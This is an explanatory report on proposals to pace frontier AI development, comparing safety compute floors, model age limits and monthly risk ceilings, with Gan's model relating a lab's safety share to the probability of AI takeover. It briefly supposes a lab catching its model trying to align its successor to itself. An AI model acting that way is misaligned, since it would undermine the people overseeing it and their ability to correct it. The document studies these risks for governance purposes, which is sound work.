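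The floors are far from current practice. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a lab without pacing uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 19 percent to serve customers. To meet the floors, it would have to more than triple the customers' share and cut the capability share by over nine-tenths, to 5 percent. The safety tax would be 25/5, or 500 percent, mostly because the capability share it is divided by would be so small. If capability research kept its 64 percent, the same safety floor would be a tax of 39 percent.

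### How the rules change the pace of progress

The group used its own forecasting model to project the effects of the floors, starting when AI fully automates software engineering. It assumed that the safety research would also advance capability, by the same amount as spending another 5 percent of compute on capability research. That 5 percent equals the entire remaining capability budget.

In these projections, the age limit allows faster progress than the floors at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels. The floors add most of their extra time early because early progress takes longer even without them. In Gan's version of the scenario, the lower half of the capability range takes about 15 months at full speed and the upper half about 3. A rule that doubled both times would add 15 months to the lower half and only 3 to the upper half.

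The age limit works differently because its effect depends on how much models improve in nine months. When progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is almost as useful as the newest one. In an 18-month takeoff, it would be behind by half the takeoff period. The group hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, since they should expect it to have little effect.

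Gan later estimated the delay, as did Dean and Larsen, who both work on the AI Futures Project's proposals. In Gan's model, a year's delay requires cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute or using models that are 21 months old, so a nine-month limit would gain much less than a year. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

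### Why safety research would have to be published

The AI Futures Project proposes enforcing the safety floor by having companies publish what they do with the compute. It doesn't want regulators to classify projects, because safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research. A company that used the compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

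Fuller publication makes the compute floor easier to enforce but may make the research less relevant. The most relevant safety experiments may use the code and algorithms behind a company's newest models, and a company that had to publish everything would probably keep those out of its experiments. Researchers would then be studying systems that differ from the newest models.

As a compromise, companies would publish all results by default, along with all code except approved exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure any capability progress was published.

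The group would start with a safety floor of about 5 percent because nobody knows whether the arrangement will work. A floor that low would do no great harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. For the lab that already uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, another 5 percent would make little difference. Under the full 70/25 floors, diverting the whole safety allocation would raise capability compute from the intended 5 percent to 30 percent. The group would raise the safety floor to 25 percent only once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety progress without much capability progress.

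A 5 percent floor might not require much new spending. Under the illustrative assumptions used earlier, Anthropic's safety work took roughly 4 percent of its total compute, so the main change for Anthropic would be having to publish that share.

By November, Dean and Larsen had moved away from publishing everything. In their audited compute logs, any work that advances capability would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its compute shares and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. This protects trade secrets better, but someone again has to separate capability research from the rest. It could also discourage safety work that makes models more useful, because that work would have to share the capped compute with other capability research.

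### Where the 1 percent comes from

To illustrate the risk ceiling, the AI Futures Project supposes that assessors expect a full-speed takeoff period to last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation based on risk assessments could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. The group says that, with three frontier companies, this would mean an average risk of roughly 1 percent per company per month. It offers these numbers only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is.

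A 40 percent probability is a cumulative hazard of −ln(0.6) = 0.51. The hazard at 75 percent is 1.386, so the regulation would have to remove 63 percent of it. Divided equally among three companies, 0.51 leaves each with a total of 0.17, and the average monthly hazard per company is

0.17 / M,

where M is the number of months the takeoff period lasts under the regulation.

The group doesn't give a value for M, and the note attached to the 1 percent figure is about how to define the moment of takeover instead. An average of exactly 1 percent requires M = 17, about the length of a takeoff at full speed. But the regulation is meant to slow the takeoff. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, and using that whole year would make M = 30 and the average 0.57 percent. The group could have rounded either average to "roughly 1 percent."

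| Months (M) | Average monthly hazard per company for a 40% total risk | Total risk if three companies each run at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4% | 30% |
| 17 | 1.0% | 40% |
| 18 | 0.95% | 42% |
| 30 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 46 | 0.37% | 75% |

If a regulator set the limit at 1 percent a month and the takeoff period lasted 30 months, the total risk could reach 59 percent. After 46 months at the limit, the total would be as high as with no regulation. More companies would have a similar effect. Five companies running at 1 percent a month for 18 months would also produce a total risk of 59 percent.

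The 40 percent may be optimistic too. Lifland estimated 55 percent for Plan C+, which includes domestic regulation, and using that figure would raise the 18-month average to 1.5 percent a month.

All these figures are averages, and the legal limit would probably be higher. The group expects the early months to be safer than the late ones, so a company could stay well below the average at first and exceed it later. Gan derives a limit of about 1.6 percent per company per month from the same example.

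The group acknowledges that even a 1 percent risk per month is enormous by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, or 14,000 times that limit, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. Yet the group thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to stay below 1 percent, partly because a training run could produce a much more capable model than expected.

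### Risk assessment or fixed shares

The AI Futures Project prefers a risk ceiling mainly because fixed shares slow development at the wrong time. Extra months are worth more late in the takeoff period, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with alignment and governance. Under a ceiling, a company could move quickly while it had strong evidence of safety and would have to slow down when it didn't.

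A risk ceiling also gives companies reasons to reduce risk in ways other than slowing down. Suppose a lab catches its model trying to align the next model to itself. With only compute floors, the lab could keep using the model as long as its compute shares met the floors. Under a ceiling, the assessors would raise their risk estimate, and the lab could lower it by withdrawing the model until it had a fix. Companies could also reduce their assessed risk by paying for better monitoring, or by agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient.

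All this depends on the assessors' estimates. The group's own members put the takeover risk under Plan C at about 20 to 70 percent. Spread evenly over three companies and 18 months, those estimates come to 0.4 and 2.2 percent per company per month. The same company could pass comfortably with one assessor and fail badly with another. Averaging the estimates would produce a single number, but that number would depend on whom the government appointed. Assessors would also have little practice to build on, since the existing outside risk report by METR gives no numerical estimates.

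The group concedes that companies would press assessors to find their systems safe, and that few institutions can withstand such pressure. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, because nobody could prove that a judgment was biased. Compute shares, by contrast, apply equally to everyone, and officials who ignore a violation are easier to catch.

A monthly risk limit also gives a company little reason to do alignment research that might take two years to lower risk. A safety floor would at least guarantee compute for that research. Assessments of one company's risk could miss the danger that arises if a rival steals or copies its models. In that case, some extra time at lower capability might be worth having after all.

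### Outside criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the risk ceiling interests him most, although it is harder to implement. He also likes the idea of a minimum share for safety, with the ideal number still to be determined, but sees obvious problems in defining what would count toward it.

Others doubt that anyone can measure what the rules would regulate. The group wants the government to adjust the floors according to measured capabilities, but Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out a similar problem with the age limit, because the nine months would begin when a model's training ends, and that would be hard to determine. The reader also worried that companies would build up capabilities without learning from real-world use whether the models were aligned.

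The group says the government could require pacing today with little preparation. Another reader replied that no existing law mentions compute shares or limits on training, and estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years. Most of the group's forecasts have AI automating software engineering before then. Someone replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, which is true, but a law passed that soon after an accident would be much better if it had already been drafted.

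Auditors' access is also less secure than the proposal needs. METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but only because the company agreed to it, and a company could withdraw access once an audit could lead to limits on its training. Bank examiners have a legal right of access, and one reader suggested giving AI auditors the same right.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that audited compute reports should come first. Nearly every pacing rule depends on them, including rules that don't mention compute, because a company could break any such rule on chips that nobody is monitoring. For example, an age limit on models does little if a lab can run its newest model on an unreported cluster.

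In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept the concern about AI but aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially if the government regulates badly. They would first define when automated AI research becomes severely risky, and only then give companies incentives to move resources into safer work.

The most common political objection is fear of losing to China, and outside evidence supports the group on this point. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. That is close to the group's estimate of a year to catch up. The article concludes that limits on compute or on AI-run research would use up some, but probably not all, of the American lead.

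The floors could also be too ambitious for companies to accept. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies devote 25 percent of their compute to safety only once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI capability. ptd chose this trigger by assuming that danger doubles every 5 points. The 36-point rise from GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 is about seven doublings, enough to turn the $3–6 billion lost in the most damaging AI attack so far into something like the $700 billion cost of Chernobyl. The 25 percent figure is based on the share of a nuclear plant's capital costs that often goes to safety. ptd admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified and that the commitment would not be enough, but thinks companies might agree to it.

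## From a lab's safety share to a probability of catastrophe

The AI Futures Project's proposal gives compute floors and probabilities of takeover, but it doesn't estimate how much risk a 25 percent safety floor would remove. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by Gan, links the two with a model in which a lab's safety share determines how quickly safety knowledge grows, and that knowledge reduces the hazard. Under the model's central assumptions, a lab that raises its safety share from 5 to 20 percent by taking compute from serving customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 51 percent.

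### How compute becomes risk

The model follows one lab through the takeoff period. The lab divides its compute into shares x for capability research, s for safety research and i for customers. Without regulation, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, which Gan calls full speed. Total compute, K, doubles every six months however the lab uses it, so it grows eightfold over the 18 months that a full-speed takeoff lasts.

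Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when AI beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. It rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K).

Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The factor φ(F), the productivity of research done with the lab's current model, grows tenfold over the takeoff period because better models are better at AI research. Progress is therefore slow at first and very fast at the end.

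Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × y(s), where y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05).

Here σ is the knowledge gained per month at the usual 5 percent share, and y is how many times as fast the lab learns at some other share. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, as it might come from studying models already in use, for example. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so quadrupling the share to 20 percent makes learning 1.5 times as fast overall. Even a lab that put all its compute into safety would learn only 2.7 times as fast.

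Capability and knowledge together set the hazard per month:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term is state hazard and the second is step hazard. Safety knowledge reduces both, and every additional 0.69 of S halves them. In the central case, knowledge never goes out of date, so a lesson learned in the first month protects against every later model. Adding up the hazard over the takeoff period gives H, which converts to a probability as before.

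### Where the productivity figure comes from

The AI Futures Project's worked example supplies the 18 months, the 75 percent risk at full speed and the reduction to 40 percent under a risk ceiling. Gan assumes most of the rest, including that half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard and that three quarters of it comes in the upper half of the capability range.

The most important number is σ. To find it, Gan treats the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share and compute held constant. The cumulative hazard must then fall from 1.386 to 0.511. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first models aren't very dangerous. A year of safety research must therefore reduce the original 1.386 to 0.493. This requires σ = 0.0861 a month, meaning that each month of safety research at the usual share removes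 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

The AI Futures Project made no such claim about safety research. It expected part of the benefit of a risk ceiling to come from companies withdrawing misaligned models or choosing safer algorithms, but the calibration attributes all of that benefit to a year of extra learning. Gan acknowledges that this is a modeling choice and that it makes safety research productive. The model's figure for the productivity of safety research is therefore derived from a guess about risk ceilings.

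Eli Lifland's estimate for a plan that includes domestic regulation was 55 percent, higher than the 40 percent used to fit σ. Fitting to 55 percent instead lowers σ to about 0.048 a month and raises the risk at a 20 percent safety share from 51 to about 61 percent.

### The risk at each safety share

The calculation is simplest if capability research keeps its 50 percent and customers give up the extra safety compute. Each level of capability then arrives on the same date as at full speed, and only the amount of safety knowledge changes. After counting the protection that a 5 percent share provides, the full-speed hazard is 0.381 × 9^F per unit of capability. A lab that learns y times as fast has an extra 0.0861 × (y − 1) × t of knowledge by month t, so

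H(s) = ∫ 0.381 × 9^F × e^(−0.0861 × (y − 1) × t(F)) dF, for F from 0 to 1.

The month in which capability reaches F is

t(F) = 12 × log₂[1 + 2.03 × (1 − 10^(−F))].

At a 20 percent share, y is 1.5. When capability reaches the halfway point in month 15, the extra knowledge is 0.0861 × 0.5 × 15.1 = 0.65, which cuts the hazard at that moment to 52 percent of its full-speed value. By month 18 the hazard is 46 percent of that value. Over the whole period, H is 0.716 instead of 1.386, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.716), or 51 percent.

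The table below shows the same calculation for other shares. The figures are derived from Gan's equations and don't appear in the paper in this form, but the formula reproduces a result the paper reports, a 57.7 percent risk at a safety share of 14.8 percent. The last column uses the paper's measure of the value of customer services during the takeoff period, which is proportional to the square root of the compute customers receive.

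| Safety share | Left for customers | Learning speed (y) | Cumulative hazard (H) | Risk, if 75% at full speed | Risk, if 25% at full speed | Customer services lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 1.00 | 1.39 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 10% | 40% | 1.21 | 1.05 | 65% | 20% | 6% |
| 20% | 30% | 1.50 | 0.72 | 51% | 14% | 18% |
| 25% | 25% | 1.62 | 0.61 | 46% | 12% | 25% |
| 33% | 17% | 1.78 | 0.50 | 39% | 10% | 39% |

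The first five extra points of safety share lower the risk by two percentage points each. When the share is between 25 and 33 percent, each extra point lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, while customers lose more with each increase. If the lab served no customers and split its compute equally between safety and capability, the risk would still be 29 percent.

Lifland's 60 percent estimate for Plan C, in which the leading labs devote a fifth of their compute to safety, is not far from the 51 percent in the table. This only weakly supports the table's figure, because the table is based on his own group's judgments.

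In this model, the rate of learning depends on the share of compute spent on safety, not the amount. A fifth of the lab's compute in month 18 is eight times as many chips as a fifth at the start, but it produces knowledge at the same rate. A commitment to a fixed quantity of compute, like OpenAI's pledge in 2023, therefore does much worse than a commitment to a share. Suppose a lab sets aside 20 percent of its initial compute for safety and adds nothing as its total compute grows. Its safety share falls to 5 percent within a year. If the lab then holds the share at 5 percent, the risk is about 67 percent, compared with 51 percent if it had kept the share at 20 percent throughout.

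### How much the answer moves

The full-speed risk has the simplest effect on the results. A 20 percent safety share removes about 48 percent of the hazard whatever that risk is, so someone who starts from 25 percent ends at 14 percent, and someone who starts from 10 percent ends at about 5 percent.

The productivity of safety research, σ, is harder to deal with. With the full-speed risk held at 75 percent, halving σ raises the risk at a 20 percent share from 51 to 63 percent, and doubling σ lowers it to 32 percent. Holding the 75 percent fixed makes sense for people who trust that figure but are unsure how much safety research contributes. People who discover that safety research works half as well as they thought, and that the models are just as dangerous, should also raise their full-speed estimate, because the usual 5 percent share protects them less. In Gan's earlier paper on risk ceilings,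 the full-speed risk then becomes 94 percent, and the risk at a 20 percent share becomes 86 percent.

There is also no evidence for the assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If all of it needed dedicated compute, a lab with a 20 percent safety share would learn twice as fast as one with a 5 percent share, and the risk would be 32 percent. If only a tenth of it did, the risk would be 70 percent. A lab whose safety team mainly needs better ideas or more people would be closer to the second case.

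The length of the takeoff matters about as much. If the model is refitted so that a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months and still carries a 75 percent risk, the extra learning has twice as long to accumulate. A 20 percent share then leaves a risk of about 31 percent. With a 9-month takeoff, the same share leaves a risk of about 63 percent. The AI Futures Project's published forecasts have medians from 9 to 18 months, so most of those forecasters should expect a given share to reduce risk no more than the table suggests, and perhaps much less.

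Gan's paper on risk ceilings also tests a 25 percent safety share, paid for by customers, under different assumptions about safety research. Each version keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent. The paper reports how far the risk falls, and subtracting those reductions from 75 gives the risk that remains:

| Assumption about safety research | Risk at a 25% safety share |
|---|---|
| Central case | 46% |
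| A quarter as productive | 68% |
| Half as productive | 60% |
| One and a half times as productive | 34% |
| Productivity triples over the takeoff period | 39% |
| Knowledge loses half its value over the takeoff period | 54% |
| Learning grows with the amount of compute as well as the share | 31% |
| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 47% |

The same commitment leaves a risk of 31 to 68 percent, although every row starts from the same full-speed risk. The loss of knowledge deserves particular attention because nobody knows how common it will be. Some early research is wasted if, for example, a method for finding deception in one model stops working on its successor.

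### Spending the safety compute early

For the same loss to customers, a constant safety share reduces risk less than one that starts high and then falls. In Gan's main comparisons, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during a full-speed takeoff. With that loss, the lab can keep a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, which leaves a 57.7 percent risk. It could instead start with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduce the share in steps, returning to 5 percent when capability reaches the halfway point. The risk then falls to 51.0 percent, or from 25 to 13.8 percent for people who start from the lower figure.

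A constant share would have to be about 20 percent to do as well, and customers would lose 18 percent of their services. A simple schedule achieves most of the benefit. A lab that devotes 25.8 percent of its compute to safety for the first 12 months and 5 percent afterward reduces the risk to 52.1 percent.

The extra spending stops in month 15, when three quarters of the full-speed hazard is still ahead, because knowledge gained by then protects against all of that remaining hazard, while knowledge gained in month 17 protects only against the last few weeks of it. Giving up a tenth of the compute also takes less from customers early on, because the lab has far fewer chips in the first month than in the last and its models are less useful then.

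Both advantages depend on assumptions. If learning grew with the amount of safety compute as well as the share, a tenth of a larger total would produce more knowledge, which would cancel the advantage that early spending gets from the growth of compute. Early research is also less attractive if safety researchers become much more productive as models improve, and Amodei argues that this is already happening. In the central case, the lab should never increase safety compute relative to customer compute unless productivity rises more than 3.2-fold during the takeoff period, and even that might not be enough.

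In an example from Gan's paper on risk ceilings, better tools triple productivity over the takeoff period, while forgetting halves the value of knowledge. Together, these move the best time to start a 12-month pause for safety research from the beginning to about month 9. Waiting until then lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than pausing at the beginning, so starting too early does little harm in this example.

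### Who should give up the compute

So far customers have paid for all the extra safety research. The lab could instead take compute from capability research. The resulting delay would give safety knowledge longer to grow, but it would also increase state hazard.

Gan compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research, for a lab that already has a safety share of 14.8 percent. Moving one more percentage point of compute from customers to safety lowers the risk by about 1.4 percentage points. Taking that point from capability research instead lowers the risk by about 1.7 percentage points and delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or roughly three days. The delay helps here because safety research is productive. If it were less than about a sixth as productive, taking the point from capability research would reduce risk by less than taking it from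 customers.

Delay also hurts customers, even though they keep their current compute. They get better models later, and they wait longer for the chips that capability research will no longer need after the takeoff. How much those chips are worth to them depends on how many they can use. If customers can immediately use everything except the 5 percent reserved for safety, their share jumps to 95 percent when the takeoff ends. They then lose a lot from delay, and are better off giving up some of their current compute for safety. If they can never use more than 45 percent, they lose little by waiting, and the compute for safety should come from capability research.

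If customers receive 63.5 percent of compute after the takeoff, taking extra safety compute from customers removes as much hazard per unit of service that customers lose as taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers removes more hazard per unit of lost service above this threshold, and taking it from capability research removes more below it.

The threshold rises with safety spending, because customers who have already given up a lot of compute find the next chip harder to spare. It reaches 95 percent when customers have lost about 30 percent of their services and safety's share is about 28 percent. For the 25 percent safety share in the earlier table, all the compute could reasonably come from customers if they can use the freed chips after the takeoff. For the 33 percent share, some of it should come from capability research regardless of what customers can use later.

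The threshold also depends on how quickly additional service loses its value. The central case uses a square root, so quadrupling a customer's service doubles its value. If the value rises only with the fourth root, the threshold is 240 percent. Customers can't receive more than 100 percent of the compute, so the lab should always take compute from capability research instead of customers. If the value rises with the three-quarters power, the threshold drops to 43 percent, and the lab should take compute from customers even if they can never use more than 45 percent. Gan notes that short-run estimates of demand for language-model tokens suggest that value levels off quickly, which favors taking compute from research. Over longer periods customers may find more uses for cheap AI, which the estimates don't capture.

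A lab that does a lot of capability research can also give up some of it more easily. With other assumptions unchanged, extra safety compute should come from capability research whenever that research takes more than 64 percent of compute. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to the registration statement for its stock listing. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at such a lab should come from slower capability work. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so capability research alone could be below the 64 percent threshold. In 2025 even the broader share may have been below it, since the lower bound for that year was 62 percent.

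For a modest commitment, the source of the resources matters less than the timing. When customers lose 11.5 percent of their services and can't use the freed chips, the risk is 50.1 percent under the best schedule that also cuts capability research and 51.0 percent if only customer services are cut. The source becomes important for a large commitment: if customers lose 69 percent of their services, the corresponding risks are 14.5 and 30.0 percent.

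### Safety work that also advances capability

Safety research can also advance capabilities, so Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of compute spent on capability research. At a 25 percent safety share, this is equivalent to an extra 5 percent of compute, the same spillover that the AI Futures Project assumed for its compute floors.

If capability research already has half of all compute, an extra 5 percent doesn't speed it up much, so the remaining risk at a 25 percent safety share rises by only about one percentage point. The extra 5 percent would matter far more under the AI Futures Project's full floors, which leave only 5 percent for capability research.

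Spillover also changes which commitment is best. When safety research speeds up capability, customers get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they gave up. The lab could use that gain to do still more safety research, but a regulator who doesn't know about the spillover wouldn't know to require it. When lost services are limited to 11.5 percent and customers can use the freed chips, Gan finds that a fixed rule leaves the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than the best rule for a regulator who knows how safety research works.

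The other uncertainties hardly affect the choice of rule. Gan considers 13 versions of the technology, varying productivity, how long knowledge lasts and whether danger continues after the takeoff. In the ten without spillover, one constant allocation, chosen in advance for each spending limit, is never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best constant allocation. This is because more safety research is better in all ten, and customers' tolerance for lost services limits how much the lab can do.

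The regulator would still have little idea how much risk remained. With a safety share of 14.5 percent and the underlying danger held fixed, the risk is 58 percent in the central case, 31 percent if safety research is one and a half times as productive, and 97 percent if it is a quarter as productive. A safety share is therefore much easier to defend as the best use of a given sacrifice than to translate into a probability of catastrophe.

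### What the model assumes away

The model includes only one lab, with no rivals to respond to. It represents the danger of being overtaken by limiting any delay to 12 months. Gan's companion model of three racing labs gives a 53.6 percent risk when each has a 25 percent safety share, compared with 46 percent in the single-lab model.

The calculation also assumes that the lab obeys the rule and that the regulator can see how it uses every chip. If a lab reported a 20 percent safety share but only half of that compute went to useful safety work, the 10 percent row of the table would apply, and the risk would be 65 percent instead of 51. Even with a smaller error, such as a true share of 14 percent, the risk would be about 59 percent. Labs don't yet keep the accounts that an inspector would need. According to its registration statement, Anthropic plans and assesses compute "on a total basis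 rather than by individual workload."

The estimate assumes that compute doubles every six months however the regulator divides it. In practice, a lab that had to divert a third of its chips from customers would earn less and might buy fewer chips, or investors might fund a competitor not covered by the rule. Gan argues that labs commit to most purchases years ahead, so any reduction would come too late to matter much during an 18-month takeoff. This argument is less convincing if the agreement begins several years before the takeoff.

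The final assumption is that the danger ends with the takeoff period. The justification, from the AI Futures Project, is that an AI this capable and still under control could help align its successors. If state hazard instead continued after the takeoff at a quarter of its final rate, and declined only as safety knowledge grew, the full-speed risk would be 96 percent instead of 75 percent. A constant safety share of 14.5 percent would lower it to 85 percent, compared with 58 percent if the danger ended with the takeoff.

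## Promising a level of risk instead of a level of spending

A regulator who requires a safety share knows how much compute a lab will spend on safety but not how much risk will remain. Under a risk ceiling, the regulator instead sets the level of hazard it will accept, and the lab slows down as much as it must to stay below that level. Gan's paper on risk ceilings tests both commitments in the same model of a lab's compute.

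With fixed shares, the dates of development don't depend on how well safety research works, because safety knowledge doesn't affect the pace of capability research. If compute floors leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the takeoff period ends in month 30 instead of month 18. The risk falls from 75 to 16 percent if safety research is as productive as in Gan's central case, but only to 40 percent if it is half as productive and to 60 percent if it is a quarter as productive.

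With a ceiling on risk, the dates are uncertain instead of the level of risk. A ceiling that causes a 12-month delay in the central case causes a 25-month delay if safety research is half as productive and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as productive.

### Prices and quantities

Environmental economists know this choice well. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared two ways of controlling something like pollution, charging a price for it or ordering a quantity. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the two are equivalent, because it can set a price that produces whatever quantity it wants. They differ only under uncertainty. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer 1997) explains that in climate policy, a tax fixes the marginal cost of compliance but leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while a quota fixes the amount but leaves the marginal cost uncertain.

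A risk ceiling resembles the quota because it sets the level of risk, whatever compliance costs. Committing a fixed share of compute to safety resembles the tax, since the resulting level of risk can vary.

Weitzman also worked out which instrument is better. The advantage of prices over quantities is approximately

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²),

where σ² is the variance of marginal cost, C″ is the curvature of the cost function, and B″ is the curvature of the benefit function, which is negative. Quantities are better when benefits curve more sharply than costs, so that missing the target does a lot of harm. He gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price might bring too few planes, which would be a disaster, so it is better to order the number.

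AI development may have sharp thresholds for both hazard and delay. Too much hazard could be disastrous, and so could enough delay for a rival to take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead over China at four to eight months, but expects China to need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. Catching up would take longer than the raw lead because the follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes, according to Gan's paper on international agreements.

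A regulator that promises both a level of hazard and a length of delay can't adjust either one if safety research proves less productive than expected. It can keep both promises only if it can rule out the worst cases for that productivity. Gan calls the lowest productivity that a regulator can't rule out the "productivity bound" and expresses it as a fraction of the fitted value. At the fitted value, a month of safety research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of later hazard.

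### How long a ceiling takes

In Gan's scenario, the ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6 percent each. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so a takeoff period that would last 18 months at full speed can last at most 30.

The final model is the hardest to keep under the ceiling. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times (2^5.8 is about 57).

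Even with all compute in safety, knowledge grows by only 0.236 a month, 2.74 times the usual 0.0861. Each halving takes 0.693 units of knowledge, or at least 2.9 months. The minimum time for the whole task is

T = ln(57) / (0.236 × a) = 17.2 / a months,

where a is productivity relative to the fitted value. A lab can't shorten this by pausing or by doing its research in a different order, because it still has to produce the knowledge.

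At the fitted productivity, the minimum is 17.2 months, well within the limit of 30. At half that productivity, the minimum is 34.4 months, which exceeds the limit. No policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline if productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, so a regulator who can't rule out such a low value can't promise both.

By the same formula, if the regulator could be sure only that productivity was at least half the fitted value, the strictest ceiling it could hope to keep within 30 months would be 0.082 a month, or about 2.7 percent per company. If the rival were only six months behind, meeting the original ceiling would require a productivity of at least 0.72.

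Gan gets the same threshold of 0.57 for people who think the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion, to 0.0102 a month in the 25 percent case. If the regulator kept the ceiling at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were really 25 percent, the final model's hazard would be only about 12 times the ceiling, and a productivity of 0.35 could be enough.

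Clearing the threshold doesn't guarantee success, because the calculation puts all compute into safety research for the entire 30 months, which would leave none for developing the models.

### Learning first, then repeating the path

Gan's policy for keeping both promises is called learn-then-replay. For 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and holds capability constant. It then follows the full-speed path exactly, a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken half of its compute takes an eighth. The other seven eighths stay in safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30.

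Once the lab starts training stronger models again, step hazard returns and doubles the total hazard. The lab therefore needs one more halving than in the earlier calculation, which brings the knowledge it needs from 4.05 to 4.74. At the fitted productivity, the year of learning and the 18 months of replay produce

0.0861 × (2.74 × 12 + 2.59 × 18) = 6.84.

The policy therefore works if productivity is at least 0.69 times its fitted value (4.74/6.84). Between 0.57 and 0.69 times that value, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor shown that none exists.

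If safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a 75 percent risk at full speed, but that figure assumes the fitted productivity. At the lower productivity, with models just as dangerous, the full-speed risk would be about 88 percent. At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent risk.

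Customers lose all the value of the services they would have received in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year figure is lower because services become far more valuable later, as compute grows and models improve. At full speed, five years of services are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two years.

Better evidence about safety research would let the lab keep the promise with a smaller loss of services. If the regulator could rule out any productivity of safety research below the fitted value, the lab would need to learn for only 7.5 months. It would then give 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The loss would be 4.1 percent of services over five years and about half of services over two years. The remaining risk at the fitted productivity would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent,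 because this policy has no safety margin.

A lab with no customers for 30 months would have no customer revenue, yet Gan assumes that its compute keeps doubling every six months. If the lab could add no chips during the year of learning, and its compute grew as usual afterward, the replay would need half of the lab's compute instead of an eighth. By the same arithmetic, the productivity bound would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78. The policy could still work, but the lab would need another source of money for chips.

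A slower takeoff makes the promise easier to keep, but customers give up more. If the takeoff period lasted 36 months at full speed, the bound would be 0.59. Customers would get nothing for four years and lose 43 percent of their five-year services.

### How much risk a monthly ceiling allows

Gan's ceiling permits a hazard of 0.0492 in each of 30 months. The resulting total hazard of 1.48 means a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly higher than the 75 percent for full speed with no regulation. Without a deadline, the total hazard would have no upper limit, because a lab could stay at the ceiling forever.

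The actual risk depends on how the lab complies. Suppose the lab slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, then moves the freed compute into safety research. At the fitted productivity, it runs at full speed for the first 13 months and accumulates a hazard of 0.20. It then spends about 17 months at the ceiling, which adds 0.83. The total risk is 64.5 percent, compared with 2 percent for learn-then-replay under the same ceiling and deadline.

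A regulator could avoid this problem by limiting cumulative hazard instead. A budget of 0.51 for the whole takeoff period would cap the risk at 40 percent, and a lab that used up most of it early would have little left for its most dangerous models. Gan points out that this budget would have the same difficulty with the deadline, since the lab would still need time to learn. Assessors would also have to judge the risk over the whole period in advance, when they may find it hard to judge even the next month's.

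### Floors, pauses and ceilings compared

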